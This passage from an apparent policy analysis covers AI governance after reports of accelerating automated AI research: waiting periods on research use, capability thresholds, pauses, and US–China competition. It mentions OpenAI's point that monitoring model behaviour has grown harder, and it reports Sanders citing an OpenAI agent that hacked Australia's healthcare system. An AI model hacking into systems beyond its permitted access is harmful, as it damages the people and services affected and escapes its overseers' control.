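How serious this is depends on what happens when the tests are inconclusive. Amodei would let the government block a model that presents an unacceptable risk, so a model of uncertain risk would presumably go ahead. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would put the burden of proof on the developer. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need government authorisation to develop the most advanced models and approval to deploy them, so a model of uncertain risk would have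 to wait. If tests are as unreliable as Westover and Sheffield believe, the rule for inconclusive results will matter more than what the tests measure.

thezvi supports Amodei's proposals but doubts that risk reports and tests will constrain a company that wants to get around them. He notes that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own. He also says that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. If evaluators can't see how a company trains its models, they can't tell officials whether its application for approval is accurate.

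OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would define these thresholds mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. To pass the first, developers would have to show that they can monitor their models' behaviour, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have improved. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI acknowledges that interpreting shared standards will take judgement. If developers interpret the standards themselves, they will face the same commercial pressure that makes the standards necessary.

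### Limits on AI doing AI research

A regulator could restrict how companies use new models in research rather than how they train them. Amodei suggests a waiting period during which companies may not use a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an authority could extend it considerably, according to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

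The wait sets a minimum time for each cycle of the feedback loop. Even if the research and training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four cycles a year and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26. If Toby Ord is right that runaway growth needs a loop time that shrinks quickly towards zero, any fixed wait would prevent the most extreme outcome.

A 90-day wait would slow development relatively little at first. If one pass through the loop takes nine months, the wait makes it about a third longer. If automation later cuts a pass to one month, the same wait makes it four times as long. The limit therefore restrains a very fast loop much more than a slow one, which is useful when nobody knows how fast the loop will become.

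But the waiting period doesn't limit how much better each model can be, or stop staff from using older models while they wait. Progress could still become several times faster than it is today. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, makes this criticism in the Common Dreams article, calling the waiting periods "too fast" and saying that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop a dramatic acceleration. The power to extend the wait would partly address this, but only if the authority is willing to use it. Amodei's separate proposal to moderate how quickly capabilities advance across the industry addresses the problem more directly.

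Companies could also avoid the wait by releasing models in small steps. Suppose a company's models improve by 30 index points a year and it releases one every month, so each is 2.5 points better than the last. If the law counts only gains of five points or more as significant, none of these models will have to wait. A regulator can prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

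To enforce a limit on research use, inspectors would need to see what a company's agents are working on. They would also have to separate work on capabilities from work on safety, since a limit that covered both would slow the research that makes the next model safer. Some projects serve both purposes. For example, an agent that finds faults in training code might make a model both easier to control and more capable.

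### Slowing down or pausing

"Pacing" means intentionally slowing the development of AI capabilities, which could allow time for precautions such as better laboratory security and alignment research, as Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* explains. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. A regulator could set the limit at the fastest pace its lead time allows and raise it as the lead time gets shorter, which would give developers a reason to help the regulator work faster. But a company may not know exactly how capable a model will be until it has trained it, so the law would need a rule for models that exceed the limit, such as keeping them out of use until the limit rises to their level.

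The Sanders–Casar bill goes much further. It would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). It would also permanently ban superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The department could order companies to disconnect, modify or disable dangerous systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

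The pause would last until the department had finished its rules, so its length would depend on how fast officials worked rather than on what they learned about the danger. If setting up the department and writing the rules took two years, the pause would last two years, even if safety research advanced faster than anyone expected. Companies could probably keep building data centres during the pause unless the law stopped them, and would resume with more computing power when it ended.

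A ban on superintelligence also needs a definition that a court can apply. Computers already exceed people at some specialised tasks, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across enough abilities become unacceptable. OpenAI's version would limit how far AI can exceed people, but raise the limit as safeguards and human abilities improve. Supporters of a ban would see the movable limit as the main weakness of this version, since the companies that want to raise it would also supply much of the evidence that raising it is safe.

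Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes developers can build it safely, or why he expects Anthropic to notice if that stops being true. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If Amodei would, the main obstacle is getting everyone to agree. Otherwise, a treaty with China wouldn't change his mind, and the disagreement is about AI's benefits and whether careful development is safe enough.

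### The case for staying gradual

Some people who would keep the gradual approach doubt that the feedback loop can run for long. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of self-improvement to a microphone picking up its own speaker, which produces noise rather than a better signal. He argues that agents copied from one model tend to converge on similar ideas, and that something outside the loop has to supply variety and judge which changes are improvements. If he is right, acceleration might fade without intervention, and a pause would sacrifice useful research for no benefit.

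His argument is strongest against the idea that AI will improve itself without people. It's a weaker defence of current rules, because they can fall behind even when people still do much of the work. METR found that the pace had doubled at a company where people still choose the goals and make the most important contributions. If the acceleration soon fades, a government that has only prepared duties and hired auditors will have lost little.

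Others accept that research is speeding up but expect its effects to arrive slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor take this view of adoption, and Chan and colleagues give several reasons why it might hold even after an intelligence explosion. AI may surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally. New technologies also need physical experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval, none of which AI can speed up without limit. AI could also speed up safety research. All this would give regulators time to learn from early uses, such as those in medicine or manufacturing.

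The same paper explains why other areas may not have that time. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, distribute and administer each vaccine dose. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely digital, so defenders might keep up if they use AI as quickly as attackers do. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to keep gradual rules for many products, but not to postpone protection against pandemics.

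The Trump administration's main argument against slowing down is competition. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that in September the president said whoever wins with AI wins, and called people asking for a slowdown a negative force. If a lead in AI brings a decisive military or economic advantage, a country that slows down alone may be worse off than one that accepts some risk. The administration has encouraged companies to police themselves instead.

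Amodei answers that the US can regulate at home and still stay ahead of China. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, protect model weights and algorithmic secrets, and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. He also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since one careless company could endanger everyone. Chan and colleagues add that staying ahead can be dangerous, because a rival that expects to fall hopelessly behind may threaten or take action before the leader's advantage becomes decisive.

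### Whether one country or company can act alone

Companies have already slowed themselves down a little. Anthropic delayed training its next model, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. A company can pause for a few weeks, but it would find a long slowdown much harder to justify to its investors while its competitors continued.

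Amodei hopes that good practices will spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's safety measures to attract staff and customers. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising access to embedded evaluators. But hosting an evaluator is a far smaller sacrifice for a company than falling behind, so OpenAI's promise doesn't show that competitors would copy a long delay.

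A country with several leading developers can do more, because it can slow all of them together. The US is in this position, and how long it could act alone depends on its lead. Suppose American companies are 10 index points ahead of Chinese ones and a US law limits their progress to 15 points a year. Chinese companies would catch up in two years if they gained 20 points a year, or in five if export controls held them to 17. If they depend on distilling American models, slower American progress will slow them too. These numbers are illustrative, but a government could estimate the real ones and review its limit as the gap narrows.

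Countries without leading developers can't set the pace of AI development, but they can require evidence from companies that want to sell there, prepare their own defences, and help develop ways to verify an international agreement. Chan and colleagues recommend starting on verification before any agreement exists, since governments won't accept limits if they can't check that rivals respect them. They also suggest sharing incident reports, holding war games about an intelligence explosion, and clarifying whether and how a country would deter others from scaling up automated research.

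In September, the White House announced an AI incident hotline between the US and China. On 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "some joint guardrails", but he gave no specifics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). A hotline can reduce the risk of misunderstanding during an emergency, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

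### What governments did after November

METR published its finding on 5 November and Anthropic declared its threshold met on 10 November. Nine days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected regulation that would "control and stifle" AI. News reports disagree about what he opposed. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* describes it as "robust" regulation, while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) describes it as "globalist". Opposing robust regulation would rule out strong American rules as well as international ones, but under either description he was not offering to slow development.

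Earlier that month, the Commerce Department had issued a licensing rule for data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips there. The rule resembles part of Amodei's plan to preserve the American lead, but it doesn't restrict American research. The reports connect it to concern about China rather than to METR's finding.

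Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December and again urged a pause. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he cited cyberattacks, outages and an OpenAI agent that had hacked into Australia's healthcare system. His September bill predates the November findings and remains in committee. He plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

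The administration met the companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to set up in-house safety teams and appoint outside auditors to check their models. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. These deadlines are short by the standards of most regulation, and the auditors could become useful sources of evidence. But none of the announced commitments concerns the pace of research, and a voluntary accord gives the government no power to block a model.

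Stronger American rules probably depend on the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has said that AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes, and thinks it possible but unlikely that enough Republicans would join Democrats to override it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

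Anthropic's position on a future bill is also uncertain. Amodei says he will make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they comply with the law. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, replies that Anthropic has so far supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would override some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they pose imminent catastrophic harm. Anthropic's response to a bill containing Amodei's proposals would show whether his principles or the October draft represents its position.

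Even without a veto, new legislation would come late. A bill introduced in January 2027 that moved as fast as New York's RAISE Act would take effect in October 2028. By then, models would have gained about 26 index points at the baseline rate, or about 53 at twice that rate.
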